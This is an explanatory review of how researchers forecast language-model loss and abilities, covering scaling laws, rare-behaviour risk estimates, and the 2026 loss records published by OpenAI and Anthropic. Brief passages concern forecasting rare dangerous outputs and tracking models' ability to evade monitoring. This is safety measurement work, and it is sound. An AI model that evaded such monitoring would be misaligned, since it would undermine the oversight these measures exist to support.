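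Snell and colleagues tested this on four benchmarks where larger models were already known to succeed, using checkpoints of a model with three billion parameters. The predicted thresholds were within 0.1 of the true loss, often much closer, and in some cases the method worked with a quarter of the computing power needed to reach the threshold. An error of 0.1 is still significant, as it is twice the calculated gap in loss between Gopher and the clearly better Chinchilla. The fourfold lead in computing power is also short compared with the thousandfold lead for GPT-4, although this problem is harder. The method needs training examples for the ability in question, so it can only forecast abilities that somebody has already thought of. MMLU has no proper training set, so the researchers had to finetune on some of its test questions and evaluate on others.

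Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, avoid training altogether by pooling the scores of about 100 public models. The difficulty is that different families get different results from the same amount of computing power. Ruan and colleagues therefore place a summary of general capability, S, between computing power and the ability they want to forecast. In simplified form, with one number for S:

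S = θ × log(C) + ν

ln(success rate / failure rate) = β × S + γ

Each family has its own θ and ν, but β and γ are the same for all. If one family needs three times as much computing power as another to reach the same S, plotting success against computing power gives two separate curves, while plotting it against S gives a single curve. A family with three model sizes can then contribute to a curve with dozens of points, which helps show whether a steep rise is really a jump.

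Ruan and colleagues summarised models' abilities using ordinary benchmark scores. Across 77 models from 21 families, a single combination of the scores accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the variation, and three combinations accounted for about 97 per cent. Within a family, the main combination rose steadily with the logarithm of computing power. They report that several supposedly emergent abilities followed a smooth S-shaped curve, which they could fit using only models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They also predicted how well GPT-4 would do at tasks that require a series of actions, using only models weaker than GPT-3.5.

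GPT-4 already existed, so this was a test on held-out models rather than a forecast. But Ruan and colleagues published their fitted curves so that others could check them against future models. The GPT-4 result also relied on GPT-4's scores on simpler tests. Before a model exists, a forecaster has to estimate S from computing power, and for a new family nobody knows θ and ν.

### How many tasks follow a predictable trend

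Successful examples do not show how often forecasting works, since researchers may be more likely to publish them. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined how performance changed with pretraining loss on 46 tasks from an earlier study. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39 per cent). On the other 28, it worsened as the loss fell, changed direction, improved suddenly, or showed a noisy trend or no trend.

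Performance on the same task could also follow different patterns in different studies. On CommonsenseQA, a test of common sense, performance went up and down in one study's models and followed a clean trend in another's. The two studies had used some of the same training data but differed in details such as the number of answer options. The choice of text used to measure loss also affected the results. On one reading-comprehension test, models trained on the RedPajama collection seemed to improve sooner than models trained on another collection, C4, when the researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured it on computer code, the C4 models seemed to improve sooner.

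The Apple study is much more optimistic. Krajewski and colleagues dropped the intermediate loss and related accuracy directly to computing power:

−ln(Q) = A / C^α

Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that random guessing scores zero. OpenAI's formula for HumanEval has the same form. If Q starts at 20 per cent and every tenfold increase in computing power divides −ln(Q) by 1.6, three such increases raise Q to 37, 53 and then 68 per cent.

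The researchers trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and fitted the formula separately to twelve popular benchmarks. For models trained with up to 6.7 times more computing power than any in the fit, the average error was about two percentage points. The largest error was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems. The direct formula was off by 1.5 points on average when compared with two versions of the two-step method, which were off by 4.4 and 4.7. On ARC Challenge, a two-step curve fitted the smaller models better than one of the direct curves but predicted the larger ones worse, so a curve that closely fits existing models may still forecast poorly.

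These results conflict less than they seem to. The 39 per cent is the share of tasks that fitted a simple form, not the share of forecasts that came true, and Lourie and colleagues counted sudden improvement as irregular even though an S-shaped formula might predict some of it. Krajewski and colleagues trained all their models with one recipe, chose established benchmarks, forecast less than one order of magnitude ahead and left out runs that scored within five points of chance. They say that extrapolation becomes reliable only above a threshold that differs between tasks. The training data also matter, since the models they trained only on C4 stayed at chance level in programming and maths. Forecasts therefore seem dependable when the ability is already visible, the training recipe stays the same and the next model is not much larger. Lourie and colleagues' result is the better guide for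 someone who picks an arbitrary task and has data only from other people's models.

### Forecasts tested in 2026

Developers can now predict loss very well. Marin, an open project that publishes its models and training data, built a series of models called Delphi to do this. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, a forecast registered in advance, made with 300 times less computing power than the run itself, came within 0.2 per cent of the final loss of the largest model, which has 25 billion parameters. The team then registered a forecast of 2.252 for the loss of a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters (Liang, 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*). The run finished with a lower loss, which is a better result for the developers but still an error in the forecast.

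Accuracy remains harder to forecast. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) used the Delphi models to test a new way of getting information from models that score near zero. They made the test easier by giving the model part of a worked solution, then measured how accuracy depended on the size of the hint and the computing power used in training. The large model's score without a hint is one point on the surface relating these three quantities.

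In a simplified version of their formula, H runs from 0 for no hint to 1 for the whole solution, and

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = 1.5 × (log₁₀(C) − 23) + 6H − 1

The constants here are invented. They give:

| Training FLOPs | No hint | Half the solution | Whole solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 0.1% | 2% | 27% |
| 10^20 | 0.4% | 8% | 62% |
| 10^23 | 27% | 88% | 99% |

The first two models would score so close to zero without hints that a forecaster could learn almost nothing from them. From their scores with hints, the forecaster can work out that a whole solution helps a model as much as a ten-thousandfold increase in computing power, which is enough to calculate the 27 per cent for the largest model.

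Van Adrichem and colleagues predicted the largest Delphi model's GSM8K score of 25.9 per cent to within three points, using models with at most a thousandth of its computing power. The hints here came from a stronger model that had seen the solution and influenced the choice of each token. An ordinary curve fitted to the same small models gave a prediction 13 points too low, and adding models with up to a tenth of the target's computing power only reduced the error to 12 points. Across several model families and three tests, including competition maths and the very difficult questions of Humanity's Last Exam, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

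These are the strongest results so far for abilities that small models barely show. But the large models already existed, and the rival forecast was a simple curve, often based on almost no information. In one case, the curve predicted nearly 100 per cent for a model that scored 12 per cent. The method also needs a correct worked solution for every problem, which will be hard to obtain for problems at the limit of human knowledge. Chance differences between training runs also affect its accuracy. With one run instead of several for most model sizes, the average error on the Delphi series rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points.

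Poor settings in small models may explain some earlier failures. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters using many combinations of settings such as the learning rate. When they chose the best of 4 or 16 combinations at each size, they found no usable scaling law for the loss. A law became visible with 64 combinations and accurate with 256. Larger models were less sensitive to these settings, and the share of combinations that came close to the best possible loss rose from 8 per cent at 4 million parameters to 28 per cent at 134 million. Even with good settings, small errors grow as the curve is extended further, so Lourie, Cho and colleagues recommend small models more for comparing designs than for forecasting exact numbers.

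They also rely on a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with the same loss have the same abilities if they learned from the same data. When the training data differs, the link between loss and abilities is weaker. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites evidence that models with nearly identical loss can differ substantially on other tasks. Even where the link holds, forecasters can use it to predict a new model's abilities only if someone has already trained a model to that loss on that data.

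Another approach is to forecast during training. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts a model's later accuracy from its accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens. The network learned to do this from public checkpoints, without a preset formula. On 66 tasks, its average error was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for an S-shaped curve. Because it uses information from the training run, its error is not comparable with that of a forecast made before training.

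Internal changes might also serve as a warning. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports forecasts of when induction heads would form in individual runs, based on an earlier change inside the network, including a test with success criteria registered beforehand. Unusually, the study also measures false alarms, using runs in which induction heads could not form because the necessary data had been removed or the architecture changed. In simple artificial languages, the warning sign never appeared in ten such runs. In a language designed to make information about the previous token useful in its own right, the sign appeared in all ten runs, although no induction heads followed. Combining several signs from the known mechanism removed the false alarms. The forecasts answer the complaint that such evidence is always retrospective, at least for induction heads, but researchers had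 already worked out their mechanism, and for most abilities nobody knows which sign to look for.

Most of these forecasts concern pretraining. Post-training can change a model's scores a great deal even when pretraining computation stays the same, so two models with the same forecast may end up with very different scores. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) therefore estimates the best score that developers can attain with a given amount of computing power, rather than the average. Developers can use this estimate to judge what is possible, but not to predict how a particular model will score.

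### Will the model get this question right?

Forecasting a finished model's answers is a different problem. Anyone can test the model as often as they like, but not on every input it will receive. Its average score also does not show which questions it will get wrong.

Lexin Zhou and colleagues (2025) predict whether a model will answer a question correctly from the demands of the question, in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They wrote 18 scales for demands such as reasoning and specialist knowledge, and a language model rates each question on every scale. A separate classifier, trained on the past successes and failures of the model being tested, uses these ratings to estimate that model's chance of answering a new question correctly. Suppose a model has answered 95 per cent of questions correctly at reasoning level 2, 60 per cent at level 3 and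 15 per cent at level 4, with the other demands held equal. For a new question at level 3, the forecast is a 60 per cent chance of success.

The researchers tested the method on 15 language models and 63 tasks. It predicted success on individual questions better than classifiers that worked directly from the wording, and its advantage was greatest on tasks and benchmarks absent from the training data. This matters to users because their requests rarely come from benchmarks used in training. The scales can also help explain why a model is likely to fail, for example because a question requires more specialist knowledge than the model has.

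A demand profile still leaves out much of what determines an answer. Two questions with the same profile get the same forecast, even if the model answers one correctly and the other wrongly. Among questions with a forecast of 60 per cent, the method can be perfectly calibrated without identifying the 40 per cent that the model will get wrong. It also predicts only whether an answer will be correct, not what the model will write. Each model needs its own record of results, because even runs that differ only in their seed can have similar average scores but disagree on many questions.

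### Behaviours too rare to appear in a test

The answers that matter most for safety may be very rare. If a model gives dangerous instructions once in a million requests, a test with 1,000 requests has a 99.9 per cent chance of missing them. A service that uses the model to answer ten million requests a day would produce about ten such answers daily.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) presents a way to estimate such risks from a much smaller test. Each query has an elicitation probability, the chance that the model will respond with the behaviour in question. Researchers can calculate the probability of a specific response by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, even if the model never produces it during the test. This lets them distinguish a chance of one in a thousand from one in a billion, which they could not do by recording only whether the behaviour occurred.

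The forecast uses the highest elicitation probabilities in the test, which belong to the most dangerous queries. The researchers found that the highest probability tends to rise in a regular way as the number of queries grows. For example, its negative logarithm might shrink by a third with every tenfold increase in the number of queries.

| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
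| 1,000 | 0.0001% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 0.2% |
| 1 million | 1.7% |
| 10 million | 6.5% |

A developer who had tested only 10,000 queries could estimate the last three rows from the first two. In this invented example, no tested query has more than a one in 10,000 chance of producing the behaviour, but among ten million queries, at least one would be expected to produce it about once in every 15 attempts. The researchers report successful forecasts for up to a thousand times more queries than they had tested, on behaviours that included help with dangerous chemistry.

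The calculation depends on the most extreme queries in the test, so a few unusual ones can change the result considerably. It also assumes that real users will send the same kinds of queries as the test. If they find a new way of asking, the forecast may be far too low. The researchers suggest checking for each forecast whether the assumed statistical distribution fits, and adding estimates of uncertainty. They also propose monitoring the highest elicitation probability while a model is in use to detect changes in what users ask.

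Developers can instead search for queries that trigger a behaviour. They may find a query so contrived that nobody would send it, or miss an ordinary one because they searched in the wrong place. The statistical forecast avoids the first problem by starting from a sample of queries, but it estimates only the risk that some query will trigger the behaviour and does not identify the query.

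## Training loss and new abilities in frontier models

Developers can forecast a model's loss much better than its abilities. The link between the two has been hard to study in the most capable models because the companies that build them rarely publish training losses. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published training losses for models going back to GPT-3.5 and Claude 1, so people can now compare a model's loss with the abilities it turned out to have.

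### Thresholds shared by models of different sizes

Some of the best evidence that loss is a guide to abilities comes from models that Du and colleagues trained in three sizes. When they plotted checkpoints' scores against loss, all three sizes lay on nearly the same curve, so a small model scored about as well as a large one that had reached the same loss sooner. On exam questions and primary-school maths problems, the models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2. On several other tasks, scores rose steadily from the start.

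Du and colleagues therefore proposed defining emergent abilities by loss instead of size, so that an ability is emergent if models with a lower loss have it and models with a higher loss lack it. This improves on Wei and colleagues' definition because it treats a larger model and a longer training run as two ways to reach the same loss. But Du's group trained all three models on the same data, and the link between loss and abilities is weaker when the data differ. They also found the threshold only after their models had crossed it. The threshold of 2.2 means little outside their experiment, since loss depends on the text used to measure it and on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

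### OpenAI's loss record

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's base models on a fixed set of the company's own code that it had kept out of the training data. According to Weights & Biases, which sells tools for training AI models, OpenAI prefers private code to public tests because models trained on much of the internet have often seen the test questions or close variants. A higher score on a public test may therefore only reflect better memorisation.

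overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. The last column of the table is e^(−loss), the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the correct tokens.

| Model or forecast | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to solve open problems in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
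| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% |

Small differences in loss add up over a longer text. Over 100 tokens, the model with a loss of 0.76 assigns the actual code about three million times the probability that GPT-4 does.

Training loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but Don't Worry About the Vase points out that it then changed little until GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's models became far more useful in those years, and the blog attributes nearly all of this to post-training and to reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The main exception was GPT-4.5, which was simply larger. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

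Pachocki's forecast gives a narrow range of loss, but nobody can tell from it which abilities will appear in that range. Pachocki also makes the slightly more specific prediction that an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining methods, like the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

It is also too early to call 0.76 a threshold in Du and colleagues' sense. They compared models that differed only in size and length of training, whereas the model that made the mathematical breakthroughs probably had better post-training than its predecessors as well as a lower loss. To separate the two effects, OpenAI could take base models with losses of, say, 0.90, 0.83 and 0.76, give each the same post-training and test them on the same problems. If only the model with a loss of 0.76 solved any, the loss would be a much more convincing explanation.

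### The faster fall in 2026

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They fitted two connected straight lines to the losses of the released models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. At the later rate, the loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months.

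The factor of seven is uncertain, because OpenAI's record covers only 13 models and few of them date from 2026. METR now puts the increase at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. The earlier slope also averages over a sharp drop and a long flat stretch.

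The philosopher Toby Ord raised the concern that the bend in the curve could be an artefact of measurement. *Don't Worry About the Vase* doubts this explanation but notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data.

A change of tokenizer could also distort the curve. Suppose two models predict a file of code equally well, each with a total loss of 900. If the first model's tokenizer splits the file into 1,000 tokens, its loss per token is 0.90. If the second's splits it into 950, its loss per token is 0.95, so it looks worse. OpenAI switched to a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected its graph for this. The switch could have hidden some progress after GPT-4. A tokenizer change could explain the steep fall in 2026 only if OpenAI had since switched to one that splits code into more tokens.

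Newer models may also train on more code, which would lower their loss on OpenAI's code without making them better at anything else. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the methods and text collections of different years. Because the training data differed, they compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than by their loss on a fixed text. Between 2019 and 2025, better data reduced the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better model designs and training methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If the same is true of frontier models, much of the progress in pretraining comes from changes in training data, which also make losses hard to compare.

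The emphasis on code may matter less than it seems. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the losses of 19 models with public weights on web pages, code and a mixture of other texts. All the texts were newer than the models' training data. The models' losses on code correlated strongly with their losses on the other two kinds of text, though this might not hold for OpenAI's models.

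The other main explanation is that OpenAI's pretraining improvements arrived late and all at once. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then solved the problem. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. gw estimates that GPT-6.2 followed five or six months later, which left time for another large training run of three or four months. On this account, OpenAI also had computing power that it had not yet used for pretraining, so it could train several larger models in quick succession.

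gw does not claim that this is certainly true, only that other explanations should have to beat it. It requires nothing unusual, and the timing fits. A graph of loss against training computation would help to test it, and Raschka would like to see one. If the 2026 models lay on the same curve as the older ones, larger training runs would be enough to explain the fall. If they lay below it, better methods or data must have contributed.

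Anthropic's loss record, which appeared after gw's comment, also favours this explanation over a pure artefact. According to Techkoll, METR finds that Anthropic's loss seems to have fallen faster in 2026 too, but with a less distinct bend, partly because it had kept falling in the years before. One would expect this pattern if OpenAI had a backlog of improvements and Anthropic did not. But Anthropic also measures its loss on code, so the faster fall at both companies could also have come from putting more code into their training data.

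### Abilities gained at the same loss

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's record on 4 December in a reply to Pachocki. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that the record runs from Claude 1 to the company's latest internal models. Because Anthropic and OpenAI each use their own code, only the shapes of the two curves are comparable.

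Kaplan objects that loss misses much of what makes a model capable. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, gives the losses of four OpenAI models and their scores on AECI, an index of general capability.

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 also have almost the same loss, but score 130, 133 and 140. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning.

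OpenAI measures the published loss on the base model, before reinforcement learning starts, so it could not have reflected these gains. Raschka describes pretraining as giving a model knowledge and post-training as letting the model access that knowledge. If that is right, two products made from the same base model can differ greatly in ability. Pachocki acknowledges part of this problem, noting that chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower a model's loss.

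Loss may still separate stronger models from weaker ones when their post-training is similar. In the table, GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o and scored ten points higher, and neither is a reasoning model. Loss fails to separate them when post-training differs. For example, o3 is more capable than GPT-4.5 despite having a higher loss.

Kaplan also objects that developers can shift the loss by changing the training recipe or the format of the evaluation. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that assigns the letter Z a probability of zero. Its loss is infinite on any text that contains a Z, yet it could be extremely capable. Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits below which they will not push the loss until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan's remaining objection is that such limits might drive developers towards reinforcement learning, which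 could be more dangerous. Anthropic instead plans to track several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

### Why the capability indices kept their pace

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the best-known index of capability, combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Neither the ECI nor a similar index from METR shows a change of pace in 2026, when OpenAI's loss started to fall faster. If loss and capability moved together, both indexes should have sped up then.

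The ECI's rise had sped up earlier, while the loss was almost flat. Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, found that the best score began to rise 90 per cent faster in April 2024, around the time that reasoning models appeared and developers turned to reinforcement learning. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's thread that began in 2024, breaks the trend down by company. The 2024 speed-up came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed nothing similar until late 2025, when their progress also roughly doubled in speed. nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning caused both changes and that Anthropic adopted it later, although others attribute the second change to AI agents that help develop new models.

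On 5 December 2026, the METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed an explanation for the mismatch between loss and the indices. As Techkoll describes it, models differ both in how well they predict a single token and in how well they use many output tokens. A model that uses many tokens well can get better test results even if its loss hardly changes.

An invented example shows how large this effect could be. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time solves 35 per cent of ten-step problems (0.9^10). If it learns to check its work and corrects half of its errors, it gets each step right 95 per cent of the time and solves 60 per cent of the problems, even if its ability to predict the next token of someone else's code has not changed.

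According to the METR researchers, the relative contributions of better token use and lower loss have varied among OpenAI's models over time. If better token use added 12 points to an index in 2025 and 5 in 2026, while lower loss added 3 and then 10, the index would rise by 15 points in both years, even though the loss fell much faster in 2026. The researchers present this only as a possible explanation, in a kind of note that METR reviews less thoroughly than its research reports.

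The explanation works only if the two trends offset each other quite closely. That would be a coincidence, unless OpenAI moved people and computing power from one kind of improvement to the other. It might also take more than a few months of scores for a change of pace to show in the indices.

Some indirect evidence supports the 2024 part of this account. Epoch AI looked for a speed-up in four measures of progress and did not find one in an index based on WeirdML V2, a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions. The METR researchers' explanation similarly predicts that, in 2026, scores on tests that allow very few output tokens should have started to improve faster when the loss did.

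### Open models with the same loss

Single pairs such as GPT-4o and o1 show that capability can grow at a fixed loss, but not how fast it usually does. Ivanov estimated this from the 19 open-weight models, which range from 8 billion to a trillion parameters and came out between January 2025 and July 2026. All of them are reasoning models with a public base model. Ivanov fitted the formula

ECI score = a + b × (loss of the base model) + c × (release date in years)

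and adjusted the losses so that differences between tokenizers would not matter. The constant c is the answer to the question, because it gives the expected difference in score between two models that have the same loss but came out a year apart. The estimate was 6.9 points a year, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same era, so progress at a fixed loss was 6.9 / 13.3, or 52 per cent, as fast. The formula accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in scores.

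Release date stands in for everything besides loss that changed over time. Better post-training is probably the largest part, but newer models may also have learned from data that suited the benchmarks better. Newer models also tend to have lower loss, so the two effects are hard to separate with only 19 models. Ivanov found that the result hardly depended on the kind of text used to measure loss, but could change more when the analysis used models from only one developer.

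Ivanov warns that the figure may not apply to the leading closed models, and judging by the numbers in Kaplan's reply, it seems not to apply to all of them. Claude Sonnet gained 10 points in the eight months between versions 3.5 and 3.7, or about 15 points a year. OpenAI's models gained 22 points in the eleven months between GPT-4o and o3. If the two indices have similar scales, post-training improved these models at least twice as fast as Ivanov's average. Anthropic and OpenAI were both adopting large-scale reinforcement learning at the time, and the rate could fall once the easiest gains are gone. Predicting abilities from a forecast of loss therefore also requires a forecast of post-training gains, and there is no scaling law for those gains as reliable as the one for loss.

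### Confidence and correct answers

Even without any post-training, a lower loss does not guarantee more correct answers, because loss also depends on how confident a model is. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, a preprint from January 2026, analyses this mathematically. Suppose that two models answer questions with two options. Each gives a probability of c to the option it prefers and 1 − c to the other, and its preferred option is right with a frequency of a. Its average loss is then

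−a × ln(c) − (1 − a) × ln(1 − c)

| Model | Share of correct answers (a) | Confidence (c) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| B | 85% | 0.99 | 0.70 |

Model B answers more questions correctly but has the higher loss because it is very confident in its wrong answers. Greater confidence lowers a model's loss only if the model is accurate enough to justify it.

The preprint also proves that, under certain conditions, a transformer that predicts one sequence correctly and confidently must get some other sequence wrong despite a very low perplexity. In a long sequence, one bad prediction barely raises the average loss. If a model gives 9,999 tokens a probability of 0.999 each and the remaining one a probability of 0.001, its average loss is only 0.0017. But if that one token is a digit in a sum or a bracket in a program, the whole output may be wrong.

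These results limit what one can infer from small differences between models. They matter less for the overall trend, because the drop from 0.91 to 0.76 is large and pretraining itself rewards models for having the right amount of confidence. But a few crucial tokens still have little influence on the average.

### Where abilities fall on the curve

Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would fall where on OpenAI's scale. Taken literally, this is hard to dispute. OpenAI had not published the scale, so nobody outside the company could have made such a prediction. Employees could have, but OpenAI has not released any record of one.

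Taken literally, though, the remark also assumes that each ability appears at a particular point on the loss scale. GPT-4o and o1 are at the same point, but o1 solves problems that GPT-4o cannot, so loss can at most determine where an ability appears for a given kind of post-training. If researchers fail to predict where an ability appears, the reason could therefore be that they did not foresee reinforcement learning, rather than that loss and abilities are unrelated.

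The remark is too strong as a general claim about prediction. OpenAI forecast part of GPT-4's programming score from much smaller models, and Snell and colleagues predicted the loss at which abilities would appear on four existing tests. Their predictions were off by up to 0.1, and a forecast for frontier models would have to be more precise. Losses on different texts are not directly comparable, but on OpenAI's scale an error of 0.1 would be three times the difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, and two-thirds of the difference between GPT-4 and the model that solved open problems in mathematics.

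The remark is strongest for the abilities that matter most, those that no existing model has and nobody has written a test for. An engineer who knew in 2023 that OpenAI's loss would one day reach 0.76 would have had no formula for predicting from that number whether a model could prove an open conjecture. Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70 has the same limitation, and "transformative capabilities" is so broad that almost any impressive result would seem to confirm the forecast. A more informative forecast would list specific tasks, with a probability for each and a description of the post-training, and would be checked when a model reaches that loss.

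### Forecasts by people

People also predict abilities by combining trends with their own judgement, without a formula. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of such forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting contests, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

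Todd's forecast was more bullish than most, but it put the best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, at only 32 per cent by the end of 2026. The best score reached 94 per cent by September. Superforecasters were much closer on revenue. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the figure had reached $100 billion in July.

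Forecasting errors are more useful when most of them are in the same direction than when they are scattered, because forecasters can correct for them. But 18 months is a short period, and many of the questions concern the same underlying trend, so the forecasts could easily have been wrong together. Raising every new estimate by the size of the past error would give poor forecasts if progress slowed.

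These forecasts are also harder to make than extrapolations from small models, which usually start from a known loss or amount of computing power. Todd's forecasters had to predict what would happen by a certain date. To forecast the FrontierMath score correctly, they had to predict how much developers would spend on training, how quickly pretraining and post-training would improve, and how much those improvements would change the score. When they were wrong, we cannot tell from the result which of these they misjudged.
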